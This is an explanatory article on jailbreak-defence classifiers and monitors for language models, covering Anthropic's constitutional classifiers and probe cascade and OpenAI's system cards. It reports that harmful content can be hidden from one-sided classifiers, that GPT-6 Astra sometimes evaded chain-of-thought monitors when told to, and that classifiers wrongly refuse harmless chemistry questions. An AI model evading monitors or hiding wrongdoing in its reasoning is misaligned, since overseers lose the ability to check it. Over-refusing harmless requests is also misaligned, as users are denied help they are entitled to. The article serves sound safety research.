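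The evidence for the improved version is weaker in one respect, because it faced only automated tests, whereas people in the bounty programme attacked the strict version. The researchers also chose the improved version's thresholds partly based on results against their own collection of attacks, although many of those attacks used techniques absent from training.

A further test compared the two routes on a sample of prompts from the bounty programme. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16 per cent of them, and one with safety training to about 14 per cent. With an input classifier the figure was 2 per cent, and with both classifiers it was 0.5 per cent. The classifiers clearly did more than safety training for this model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but refusal training may have improved since then.

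### The 2026 version

Further testing showed that attackers could sometimes hide harmful content from classifiers that processed only one side of a conversation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) therefore built an "exchange classifier" that processes each answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but took 50 per cent more compute to run than the earlier pair.

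To cut the cost, they put a cheap monitor in front of the expensive one. The cheap monitor is a linear probe, which reads the values inside Claude as it writes. If ψ_t is the list of internal values at token t, the probe's estimate that the exchange is harmful is

p_t = σ(Wᵀψ_t + b),

where W and b are numbers learned in training and σ converts any score into a probability. Claude has already computed ψ_t, so the probe adds almost no cost.

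The training labels apply only to whole conversations, so ordinary training would teach the probe to raise an alarm at a harmless opening. Park and colleagues had much the same problem with their robot-arm monitor. Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving the most weight in training to the tokens with the highest scores. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one unusual word could not cause an alarm.

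In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to an exchange classifier. The system then combines their scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the classifier's. If the probe gives a suspicious exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the combined score is −0.25, because the classifier's negative score outweighs the probe's positive one.

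The table compares four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
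| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

The saving in computation is large and certain. Anthropic puts the total added computation at about 1 per cent, down from 23.7 per cent. The gain in protection is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the old design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities on average, and chance would give one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, which is better evidence that reading both sides of the conversation helps. But the researchers changed the questions and the payments between rounds, so the rates are not strictly comparable.

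Anthropic says refusals fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent of traffic. In the paper's comparison, the older design refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic, so the fall is about a third. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

### False alarms

Harmful requests are rare, so most alarms from a lightweight monitor will be false, as with any rare outlier. The two-stage design makes these false alarms less of a problem. The probe flags 5.5 per cent of traffic but the system refuses only 0.05 per cent, so at most about 1 in 110 flagged exchanges ends in a refusal. The others use some extra computation, and the user never notices.

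A low average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for some users. Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. If chemistry questions made up 1 per cent of traffic and received all the refusals, an overall refusal rate of 0.05 per cent would mean that the system blocked 5 per cent of chemistry questions.

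Anthropic's later products suggest that this burden is real. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August to reduce false positives, while still barring subjects such as virology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

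When Fable 5.2's classifiers block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older and less capable Claude model answers instead, which is a milder fallback than a refusal. This resembles the Simplex architecture, in which a simpler controller takes over from a more capable one. Vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, so the limits on valid inputs now depend on the user.

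### OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI also combines the two routes, but it describes training as more important for preventing unwanted behaviour by the model itself. In its account of preparing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists its layers against misuse as trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and later analysis to find and stop abusers. The card for GPT-5.6 describes classifiers that, like Anthropic's probe, read the model's internal values and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. OpenAI also scans some conversations in full and looks for unsafe patterns across several of them.

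Cunningham and colleagues explain that the first stage of OpenAI's filter checks for dangerous subjects, such as biology, while the first stage of their own company's filter looks for signs of a jailbreak. A subject filter is simpler, but it sends all biology questions, including students' homework, to the second stage.

OpenAI published its current system card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, on 17 November 2026. Extracts in the blogger thezvi's commentary, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, show why developers need to repeat their tests after an update. The two new models resisted jailbreaks less well than earlier models, so OpenAI changed the boundaries of what they refuse. OpenAI also repeated its safety evaluations when it updated GPT-5.6 in August, and then kept the same safeguards.

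A better model can also be harder to monitor. Some of OpenAI's monitors read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within its limits better than its predecessor, but is less likely to reveal wrongdoing in this reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. According to the extracts, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading them in some tests. Terrosi and colleagues also found that improving the controller in their simulated car could make an unchanged monitor less effective.

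### Shared blind spots and missing evidence

Anthropic guards Claude models with classifiers built from other Claude models. A disguised attack that gets past the model might therefore also get past its monitor, much as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed on the same inputs. Cunningham and colleagues measured part of this risk. On attack conversations, the probe's scores agreed less with those of an external classifier than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, although all three were trained on similar data. A monitor's input seems to matter more here than whether the monitor is a separate model.

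That comparison looks at how much monitors agree with each other. It does not show how often a monitor and the model it guards fail on the same input, or whether a classifier built from another company's model would catch more of Claude's failures. Researchers could test this by running classifiers from several companies on the same successful jailbreaks.

The classifier results also come mostly from the developers, although outside groups have tested some versions. The results cover subjects such as chemical weapons, where developers can write down what they want to block. Nobody can write a similar list of the questions a model will get wrong, so the results provide little evidence on whether a separate monitor could catch ordinary errors. The share of dangerous answers that get through in real use is also unknown, because developers can count the conversations their classifiers block but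 not the harmful ones they miss.
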